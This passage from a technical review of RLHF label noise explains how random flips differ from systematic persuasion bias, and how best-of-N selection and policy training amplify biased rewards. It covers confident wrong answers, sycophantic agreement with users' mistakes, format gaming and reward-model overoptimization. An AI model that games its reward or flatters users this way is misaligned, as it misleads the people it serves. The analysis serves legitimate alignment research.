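| Correctness score | Estimated a | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 |
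| Right on 80% of pairs | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Right on 90% of pairs | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| Always right | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A score that is right on 80% of pairs removes only about a fifth of the false bias. When the score is wrong, the raters' choices still depend on the truth, and the regression attributes part of that effect to confidence, the only other variable it has that is correlated with the truth. The figures in the table would be the same with infinitely many labels, because more data makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. This contradicts Sharma and colleagues' argument that scoring errors matter little in a dataset as large as theirs.

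When LMSYS left length out of its regression on the Arena data, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. The researchers could see the effect of the missing variable because they had measured length. Leaving out one measured feature at a time, as Sharma and colleagues did, gives some idea of how sensitive the results are to missing variables, but a quality that nobody measured could matter more than any of the measured ones.

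Adding every available feature to the regression can also distort the estimate. The feature list used by Sharma and colleagues includes "persuasive", "better supported" and "well written". If an assertive tone wins votes by making an answer more persuasive, the regression assigns part of that effect to "persuasive", and the coefficient for assertiveness understates the tone's total effect.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data alone cannot fully separate features that matter from features that merely accompany them. They note that such coefficients depend on the pairs used to estimate them and may change if the answers change.

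### When the scorer is biased too

The errors in the table were random, but a language model that scores correctness may make the same mistakes as the raters and score an answer as correct because it sounds confident. Suppose the score is still right on 80% of pairs, but every mistake favors the confident answer. If the raters were unbiased, the estimate of b in the example would fall to −0.55, and they would appear to dislike confidence. If they had a bias of 0.5, the estimate would be about −0.18, and the developer would conclude that there was nothing to fix.

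Sharma and colleagues checked some of GPT-4's scores by hand and found broadly similar results when Claude 2 did the scoring. This helps rule out mistakes peculiar to GPT-4, but not mistakes that both models make. A better check is to compare a sample of the scores with gold labels, separately for confident and hedged answers.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied a similar regression to reward models in *SEAL*. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then regressed one reward model's scores on those features before and after the model was trained on HH-RLHF. The extra score for eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81, on a scale that runs from about −8 to 6. The model therefore already favored eloquence before this training, and the HH-RLHF preference labels reduced that bias. With only the final scores, researchers could easily have blamed the preference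 labels for it.

After training, the reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs the opposite way from the raters. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. The raters may have made mistakes on those pairs, or the two models may share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that people don't. Revel and colleagues consider both explanations. They also report that some feature labels changed depending on which model did the labeling, and warn that using language models to assess other language models can become circular.

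### Estimating each rater's errors

Another family of methods needs no scores for style or correctness, only several raters per item and a record of who gave which label. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979. Each rater has an error rate for each true category. For the question "Is this answer correct?", these are how often the rater rejects correct answers and how often the rater accepts wrong ones. Nobody knows the true categories, so an algorithm estimates them together with the error rates:

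1. Take the majority vote on each item as the provisional truth.
2. Count each rater's errors against it.
3. Recalculate the probable truth for each item, with more weight on the raters who made fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and both answers are equally likely to be correct. If the first rater disagrees with the other two, the odds that the first is right are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so the method chooses the first rater's answer over the majority's. This works well against careless raters. Later versions add a difficulty for each item, or add a reliability for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model.

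All of them assume that, given the true label, raters make errors independently. Persuasion violates this assumption. In dataset B from the section on agreement, where a convincing wrong answer fools most raters on a quarter of the pairs, the method would estimate each rater's accuracy at 80%, when it is actually 65%.

The method can even give the best rater's votes the least weight. Suppose convincing wrong answers again appear in a quarter of the pairs. Four raters choose the wrong answer in all of those pairs and are right on the rest, while a fifth rater is always right. The method would rate the four as perfect and the fifth as 75% accurate.

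### Separating shared from individual bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate a bias for each rater directly. Their method, Bias-Adjusted DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. An answer's score r in DPO depends on how much more likely training has made the policy to write it. The new method adds a term for rater k:

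log-odds that rater k prefers answer 1 = r₁ − r₂ + θₖ × (δ₁ − δ₂)

Here δ is 1 if an answer has a feature the developer has named, such as being long, and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is the rater's bias toward that feature. If a rater with a strong bias toward length chooses a long answer, that label influences the policy less than a label that goes against the bias.

The researchers prove that the labels determine the differences between raters' biases but not their shared level. Suppose length is worth nothing and two raters have biases of 0.9 and 0.3 toward long answers. They would vote the same way if length were worth 0.6 and their biases were 0.3 and −0.3. We can tell from the votes that the first rater leans 0.6 further toward length than the second, but not whether the two are biased on average or long answers are better.

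The method fills this gap with a convention. Training starts with every θₖ at zero, and in the experiments most of the raters' shared preference for the feature ended up in the bias terms rather than the policy. The policy therefore stays closer to its original rate of producing the feature. A developer can instead set a target rate, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative choice that the labels cannot determine.

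Estimating how the bias differs between raters requires its own assumptions. The feature must add the same amount to a given rater's log-odds on every pair, which rules out masking. Each rater must also have judged pairs in which only one answer has the feature, and the raters must share enough of these pairs to link them all.

In a test with 60 simulated raters, the researchers ended each answer with a signature and gave the raters biases toward certain groups of names. Ordinary DPO raised the policy's use of the favored names from about half to between 96% and 99%. The new method removed 81–95% of that shift, and its estimates of the raters' individual biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98. But this test suited the convention of treating the policy's starting rate as the right one, because a signature has no bearing on quality and the policy used the names about equally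 before training.

Bias is harder to estimate from real labels. In MultiPref, 227 raters chose the longer answer about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words, which is a log-odds of 0.99. The method attributed 0.69 to 0.81 of this to bias. It also removed about half of the extra length that DPO added to the policy's answers. Longer answers are sometimes better, so we don't know whether half is the right amount.

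A simpler version with one bias for all raters corrected the policy about as well as the version with individual biases. The policy has no information about who will judge its answers, so it can learn only what the raters have in common. Individual estimates are still useful for finding unusual raters, but the shared level of bias is what matters for training, and it can't be determined from the votes alone. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small set of judgments by raters known to be unbiased. If the bias concerns confidence in factual answers, a gold-label test could provide the same information.

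## What a reward model learns from random and from systematic errors

A reward model learns from mistaken preference labels as well as correct ones. Random mistakes bring the scores of better and worse answers closer together but, given enough labels, leave them in the right order. A persuasion bias makes the model add points for convincingness, and more labels only make its estimate of those points more precise. Experiments mostly support this account, although random mistakes can also make a reward model rely more on answer length.

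### Random flips

Suppose a share p of raters would choose answer 1 over answer 2, and each label then has a chance e of flipping. Answer 1 wins if a rater chose it and the label didn't flip, or if a rater chose answer 2 and the label did:

observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited labels would learn the log-odds as the difference in score between the two responses.

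Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the ranking:

observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Answer 1's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, but it stays positive as long as e is below one half. When e is exactly one half, both answers in every pair are equally likely to be preferred, and above that the ranking reverses.

The table shows the effect of 20% flips on pairs of different clarity.

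| True rate | True log-odds | Observed rate | Observed log-odds | Share of log-odds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 | 54% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 | 41% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 29% |

The clearest preferences lose the most, because no answer can win more than 80% of the time when a fifth of the labels flip.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. To have an 80% chance of confirming that raters prefer answer 1 when p is 0.8, a developer needs about 20 clean labels, 60 if 20% of labels are flipped, and 540 if 40% are flipped. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², so the increase is modest when e is small but rises steeply as e approaches one half.

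### How persuasion bias enters the score

If raters follow the label model from the first section, leaving out their individual leanings, a reward model trained on enough labels gives each answer the score

r = aq + bc

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The bias has become part of the score, and nothing in the training loss separates it from quality.

In the worked example of the gold-label test, 400 labels gave an estimate of 0.56 for b, with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.8. With 40,000 labels and the same raters, the interval would be about 0.53 to 0.58. The extra labels move the estimate toward the raters' actual bias, which isn't zero.

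The bias can reverse a ranking when b is larger than a. The persuaded rater from the first section had a = 2 and b = 2.4, so a reward model trained on labels from many such raters would score the correct, hedged answer at 2 and the wrong, confident one at 2.4. It would prefer the wrong answer no matter how many labels the developer bought.

Random flips don't create a bias like this. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels in the gold-label example would raise the two error rates from 35% and 15% to 41% and 29%. The estimate of a would fall from 1.18 to 0.63 and that of b from 0.56 to 0.27, so the noise would weaken the rewards for correctness and convincingness by about the same proportion.

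All of this assumes that the reward model can identify which answers are correct, but a real one has to infer correctness from the text. If it does that poorly, it attributes part of the effect of correctness to features that correlate with correctness, as happened in the regressions with an imperfect correctness score.

### Experiments with flipped labels

In the same paper as the choice-blindness experiment, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), on about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs. Before training, Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with the original labels and recorded their accuracy and reward margin, which is the average score of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones.

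The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed little until the flip rate was extreme, dropping by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the drop in margin.

The flip formula predicts this pattern, since flips shrink leads without reversing them. DeBERTa's halving point also fits the formula, which implies that the margin should halve at 25% flips if all the preferences are weak, and earlier if some are strong. Gemma's halving point, 32.6%, is later than the formula allows for a model that has fully fitted its labels. One pass through the data may not have been enough for its scores to settle.

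Individual rankings changed more than overall accuracy did. With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. As flips increased, the share of confident correct predictions fell from 39% to almost zero, but confident wrong predictions didn't become more common. One would expect this pattern from errors that don't favor any kind of answer.

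Other experiments show an effect in the same direction but of a different size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped, while the predicted probabilities shrank toward 50%. On one dataset, flipping 30% of labels reduced the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and how often it was right from 0.183 to 0.086, apparently because the original model was overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on a standard benchmark fell further, from 84.3% to 75.7%, when half the training labels were arbitrary. For a choice between two answers, that would be equivalent to flipping a quarter of the labels.

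Wu also tested the reward models on best-of-N selection, with up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold standard. Choosing answers with that model raised the gold score by 0.335, while choosing with a model trained with 50% of the labels flipped raised it by almost nothing. This standard suits measuring the effect of added noise, but any persuasion bias in the original labels would affect both the gold score and the test set labels, so neither could reveal it.

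### Noise and length

Wu's results suggest that random errors can do more harm than increasing the amount of data needed. Random flips favor neither long nor short answers, but the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels to 0.22 with 10% and 20% of labels flipped, and to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

Wu's headline figure for this effect is a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the two numbers come from different measures. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, while the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The 0.39 comes from the model trained on 50% flips, whose Pearson correlation was 0.15. That model's scores hardly differed from one another, but the small differences tended to follow length. That tendency still matters in best-of-N selection, where only the order counts.

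The correlation between length and score rises if the part of the score that reflects quality shrinks faster than the part that reflects length. A higher correlation therefore doesn't mean that each extra word added more points. A rise from 0.16 to 0.29 means that the spread in scores associated with length nearly doubled relative to the rest of the spread.

One plausible explanation is that noise acts like a loss of data. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, 160,000 labels with 30% flips carry about as much information as 26,000 clean ones. That may be enough to learn that raters like longer answers, but not enough to learn what makes an answer correct. If so, a model trained on 26,000 clean labels should rely on length just as heavily, and collecting more labels should reduce the problem. Wu didn't test this.

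The explanation can't account for the model trained on 50% flips, because those labels contain no information about length. That model's ordering must come from another source, such as the pretrained model or the training process. So a reward model that scores long answers higher isn't proof that its raters preferred them.

### Which pairs are flipped

The damage also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels by margin, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the original model, almost as many as with 50% random flips (44%).

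This is surprising, since calling a terrible answer better than a good one seems a worse mistake than misjudging two similar answers. Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. In ordinary training, a pair's influence is 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.5 when the two answers are tied and 0.02 when the margin is 4. But flipping the label on the pair with a margin of 4 raises its influence to 0.98, so from this argument alone we would expect the opposite result. The finding held for two models on one dataset, and its cause is still unclear.

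*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) appears to contradict it, because flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest "preference strength" improved that paper's reward model. However, the researchers used low strength to identify pairs whose labels were probably wrong, so their flips were corrections, whereas Wu's were meant to corrupt the labels.

### Three kinds of noise that favor no answer

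An older study seems to show that only the amount of error matters. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), a large reward model supplied the "true" preferences for summaries and dialogue. The researchers corrupted these preferences in three ways and used them to train a smaller language model with DPO:

- Random noise flipped every label with the same probability.
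- Stochastic noise chose the better answer with probability σ(score difference / γ), so that a larger γ produced more errors, mostly on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise added a random amount to each answer's true score and then chose the answer with the higher total.

At equal error rates, all three did similar harm. Below 30% errors, another 10 points of error lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% errors but did harm at 50%. The flip formula accounts for much of this acceleration, because going from no flips to 10% removes a fifth of every lead, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that remains.

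Gao and colleagues compare three types of random label noise, none of which favors any kind of answer. Random and stochastic noise are applied without regard to length or tone. Gaussian noise draws the errors for both answers from the same distribution, so a nonzero average cancels out. The study concludes that the rate of noise matters and its type does not, but this conclusion can't be extended to persuasion bias.

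The stochastic noise also helps to interpret Wu's result because both concentrate errors on close pairs. At worst, the noise makes the label on a close pair random, whereas Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group. The important threshold is therefore an error rate of one half within a group of similar pairs, whatever the average over the dataset. Persuasion bias pushes the error rate above one half whenever the advantage in convincingness, b × (c₁ − c₂), outweighs the disadvantage in quality.

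### A few hundred consistent labels

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) show how little data it takes to create a directional error. They took 71,600 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and deleted every pair containing the format being studied, either bold text or lists. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for that format and labeled the formatted answer as better. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 other pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer half the time.

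| Biased pairs added | Bold answer preferred | List answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The 0.70% amounts to about 500 pairs. If those labels had instead been flipped at random, the leads in the dataset would have shrunk by 1.4%, too little to notice.

The experiment's design made the bias unusually easy to learn. The labels on the added pairs all favored the same format, the responses in each pair differed only in format, and the researchers had deleted all other evidence about that format. In ordinary data, bold text appears in both good and bad answers, and many labels would contradict the pattern. The experiment shows that a small, consistent signal can affect a reward model far more than its share of the labels suggests. It doesn't show how much of a real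 persuasion bias a reward model would learn, or whether a confident tone is as easy to learn as bold text.

The researchers then trained policies with these reward models. In the simplest experiment, the policy wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. The policy already tended to use bold text and lists, and it used more of both after training with any of the four reward models, including the one without added bias. A reward model trained with extra bold pairs produced a larger increase in bold text. Removing formatted answers from the reward model's training data therefore did not stop the policy from using more formatting.

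Zhang and colleagues also compared this single round of DPO with two online methods, in which the policy keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. The two methods were PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and a repeated version of DPO. With the same number of prompts, both increased the formatting more than the single round did. After its first 20,000 prompts, repeated DPO had produced about as much formatting as the single round did with 60,000, and the amount then kept growing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy can raise its reward more easily by changing its format than by improving its content.

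### Losses that correct for random flips

If the flip rate is known, a developer can undo its average effect during training. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss on each pair with

robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the label as recorded − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. A correct label contributes too much, and a flipped one partly subtracts the excess. The average over 80% correct and 20% flipped labels is exactly the loss on clean labels. The same correction works for reward models.

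The correction doesn't restore the lost information. The researchers prove that the possible error in the trained policy still grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), a factor of 1.7 when 20% of labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are. Developers also rarely know e, and in practice the researchers choose it by trying several values.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build the flip formula into the loss. Apart from a constant, their version is

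loss = −log[(1 − 2e) × σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + e]

The scores predict the true preference, and the formula converts that prediction into the chance of the recorded label. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels for a summarization task, trained reward models on them, and used each model to pick the best of 20 summaries. GPT-5 preferred the summaries chosen with their loss to the starting model's ordinary output 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the usual loss and 68.6% for the robust loss.

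They also prove that setting e too high does no harm, provided that the better answer would always win without noise. Developers who have to guess e can't rely on this result when raters genuinely disagree. If raters split 80–20 and no labels flip, setting e to 0.2 will turn the 80% into 100%.

### Why the corrections fail on persuasive answers

Both losses treat every label as equally likely to be wrong. They correct for flips by moving each observed preference further from 50–50. If a persuasion bias has reversed a preference, the correction strengthens the reversal.

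In dataset B from the section on agreement, raters chose the correct answer 80% of the time on ordinary pairs and 20% of the time on persuasive ones. Suppose a developer corrects for 20% flips, the rate that the Dawid–Skene method would suggest for these data. Solving the flip formula for p gives (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 100% on the ordinary pairs, which is right, but (0.2 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0% on the persuasive pairs. On those pairs, the corrected model would give the correct answer no chance of being better, while an uncorrected model would give it a 20% chance.

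The newer loss has a further weakness here because it is designed to ignore labels that strongly contradict the reward model, on the assumption that they are probably mistakes. With e at 0.2, a label that goes against a lead of 4 has an influence of 0.05, compared with 0.98 in ordinary training. Once the model has learned to favor confident answers, the loss will also ignore labels from the few raters who were not misled by the confidence.

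Wang and colleagues extend their method to error rates that vary from pair to pair by setting e at least as high as the highest rate. Every rate must still be below one half, but the rate on B's persuasive pairs is 80%.

Experiments confirm that corrections designed for random noise can fail when errors are directional. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped HH-RLHF labels to favor shorter answers. With 20% or more of the labels flipped, a loss that explicitly models noise did worse than plain DPO. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used simulated robots to test a leading method for filtering out noisy labels. When the errors depended on features of the robots' movements, methods with no filter did better in most settings. But in one walking task, the filter handled errors tied to joint forces better than uniformly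 random ones.

A loss could instead estimate a separate error rate for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from the answers' length, how predictable their text is and how far apart the model scores them. If the estimated rate exceeds one half, training can treat the label as reversed, which is what a persuasive pair requires. The paper simulated errors that depended on such features by flipping 40% of the UltraFeedback labels. A small model trained this way ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO and 47.7% for the robust loss, which was worse than guessing.

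Their method can't represent persuasion bias, though, because it uses the absolute difference in length, which is the same whichever answer is longer. It can learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that the mistakes favor the longer answer. The signed difference would remove this limit, but the developer would then need gold labels to decide which labels to reverse. Bias-Adjusted DPO can't determine the raters' shared level of bias for the same reason.

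## Why optimization amplifies errors that share a direction

A persuasion bias in a reward model does harm only when a developer uses the scores to choose answers or train a policy, because both processes favor answers with high scores. Errors that favor one kind of answer shift the results toward that kind, while errors with no common direction mostly cancel. But random errors can also distort the results if there are few labels or some of the errors are very large.

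### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose quality (q) and convincingness (c) vary independently from answer to answer, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores each answer as q + 0.5c. The policy drafts 16 answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.974. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores, so it contributes 80% of the winning score on average, or 1.58. The remaining 0.395 comes from the 0.5c term, so the winner's convincingness averages 0.79.

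If we replace the bias with independent noise of the same size, the score becomes q + 0.5z, where z has the same distribution as c but is unrelated to anything in the answer. The winner's quality still averages 1.58, but its convincingness averages 0.

| Candidates | Quality, no error | Quality, bias or noise | Convincingness, bias | Convincingness, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
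| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 0 |

Bias and noise reduce quality by the same amount. Selection also favors noise that raises an answer's score, and the winner's noise term, z, averages 0.79, but readers can see convincingness and not z. A convincingness of 0.79 is higher than that of 79% of the policy's ordinary answers, and one of 1.45 is higher than that of 93%.

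In this example, convincingness stays at half of quality however many candidates the policy drafts, because the ratio b/a in the score is one half. With plentiful labels, random flips shrink both coefficients about equally. Best-of-16 selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it would pick nearly the same answers. In training with a penalty for drift, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

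### When a trait becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about any measurable trait g of an answer, such as whether it sounds confident. In their idealized model of penalized training, the policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and a larger β means more optimization pressure. The trait then changes by

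change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

with both terms calculated over the starting policy's answers. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have a higher exponentially weighted reward, and the trait grows exactly when this is so. For best-of-N selection, the change is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one.

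For a yes-or-no trait, training multiplies the odds of the trait by the average of e^(βr) among answers with the trait, divided by the same average among answers without it. Suppose β is 1 and confident answers score one point more than hedged ones but are otherwise scored alike. The odds of a confident answer then rise by a factor of 2.72. If half the policy's answers were confident before training, 73% are confident afterward. If only 1% were confident, the share rises to 2.7%. A trait's share changes little at first if the starting policy almost never or almost always shows it.

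The covariance also depends on how traits correlate in the starting policy. If quality and convincingness had a correlation of 0.3 in the best-of-16 example, even an unbiased reward model would raise convincingness by 0.53, because better answers would tend to be more convincing. With a correlation of −0.6, the biased reward model would lower convincingness by 0.22, because the effect of choosing better answers would outweigh the bias. An unbiased model would lower it by 1.06, so the bias would still make the chosen answers more convincing.

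More optimization can reverse its earlier effect. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which answers that agree with a user's mistake always score 1, while answers that correct it usually score 0 but occasionally score much more. If half the answers agree and 5% of the corrections score 5, the share of highest-scoring answers that agree rises from 50% with one candidate to 73% with two and 85% with four. It then falls to 67% with 16 candidates and 20% with 64, because a large batch probably contains a correction that scores 5. A test with few candidates may therefore wrongly predict what happens with many candidates.

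### Agreement with a user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias using pairs that contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. Their measure is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and labels are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. When it is positive, weak optimization makes agreement more common.

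The average log-odds can have the opposite sign from what a count of votes suggests. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine tenths of the mixed pairs, and 1% of the time on the rest. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement.

The researchers then measured this reward gap in three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a factual question with either a wrong guess from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average score.

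Next, they divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and had a different language model write new answers. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N selection increased agreement on the prompts with a positive gap and reduced it on the others. The theory predicts this if the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's, and the test suggests that it does. The second model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training.

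These experiments don't show that raters caused the gap, because the researchers did not estimate the bias in the labels used to train the three reward models. The instruction to support the user may also have made the answers more assertive or encouraging. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for style.

That confound complicates the study of sycophancy, but it also shows how closely related sycophancy and persuasion are. The theorem applies to both, since g can measure either confidence or agreement. The 30–40% figure does not carry over to persuasion, because it comes from prompts in which the user had stated or implied a mistake. The causes may also differ. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the misconception, whereas a confident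 answer can mislead a rater who has no opinion on the question and no wish to please anyone. Sycophancy is therefore good evidence that optimization can amplify a shared bias, but not a reliable guide to the size of the bias toward convincing answers.

### How wrong labels turn a training update

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares random and shared errors during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. A program rewards each response with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In each training step, the model answers a batch of problems, and an update then adjusts the parameters that all the problems share. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own responses account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless its error points the same way as many others.

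If each reward has an independent chance e of flipping, the expected update points in the same direction as the correct one but is (1 − 2e) times as large. Random flips likewise shrink the leads in preference data without reversing them. The flips also make each update noisier. Once a batch is large enough for a common signal to dominate, the correct part of the update grows in proportion to the number of problems, while errors with no common direction grow only with the square root of that number. With a hundred times as many problems, the correct part would be 100 times as large and the random part 10 times. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the correct part, so larger batches don't remove them.

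The researchers tested this on a single set of responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They flipped rewards either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect responses right. They measured the alignment between the resulting update and the correct one. An alignment of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the resulting update points partly backward. Because the estimates correct for sampling noise, they can slightly exceed 1.

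| Wrong labels | Alignment, random flips | Alignment, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With 20% of labels wrong, the length rule turned the update about 73 degrees away from the correct direction. With 31% wrong, the update pointed slightly backward, even though most labels were still right.

The rule makes every error favor shorter responses, so it is close to a worst case. The errors of an ordinary learned reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, also shared a direction, but its alignment on the same responses was 0.982, a deviation of only about 11 degrees. A shared error can be harmless in practice if it is small compared with the correct signal, which is one reason to measure b relative to a instead of just showing that b isn't zero.

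None of these labels came from people, and a wrong essay may be harder for people to recognize than a wrong number is for a program. The result also covers only single updates. Wilson and colleagues trained one model on correct rewards and another on rewards from majority votes among the model's own answers. The vote's errors shared almost no direction within a batch, but over nine training steps they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. On a standard set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with correct rewards. Errors that nearly cancel in each update can still leave a model less accurate than correct rewards would, and the researchers have not fully explained why.

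### When random errors become fixed

The errors in that experiment cancel because they differ for each response. A reward model learns from a fixed set of labels and then scores every later answer. If random mistakes in the labels happen to favor answers that begin with "Certainly", the reward model may learn to favor them too. The error is then systematic during policy training. The reward model gives such answers the same undeserved points every time, so optimization will push the policy to produce more of them.

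Suppose the answers in the best-of-16 example also vary in 100 independent features that have nothing to do with quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. With limited labels, the reward model gives each feature a small weight by mistake, typically 0.05 in either direction. Together these weights add an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, the same as the persuasion bias. The table compares this error with the bias as the developer collects more labels.

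| Number of labels | Random errors: quality | Random errors: typical drift per feature | Persuasion bias: quality | Persuasion bias: convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.58 | 0.08 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 4 times as many | 1.71 | 0.04 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 16 times as many | 1.75 | 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.79 |

With the original labels, the random errors reduce quality as much as the bias does. They also change the style of the answers, but only slightly in each feature and in directions that another set of labels wouldn't reproduce. Adding more labels shrinks these errors but doesn't reduce the bias.

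The error is unlikely to be spread so evenly across real features. In Wu's experiment, randomly flipping labels made scores follow length more closely, and weak models may add to that problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and that too much optimization also does harm in methods without a separate reward model.

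Optimization can go wrong even when raters make no mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold standard. It labeled pairs of answers by always choosing the one with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random flips or human bias. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The policies' gold scores rose and then fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept rising.

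For best-of-N selection, they fitted the gold score with

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting policy's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the one in the previous formula. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it began at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels generally improved the gold score.

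Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores can't explain the fall. In the best-of-16 example, such noise makes the score overstate the winner's quality, but quality still rises with every increase in N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the main cause was that optimization produced answers unlike those in the training data, where the reward model's rules no longer held. They give the example of a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher in every case because longer answers won throughout its training data. Overoptimization can also arise, they note, when raters choose answers that only appear to meet their aims, but the experiment does not capture this.

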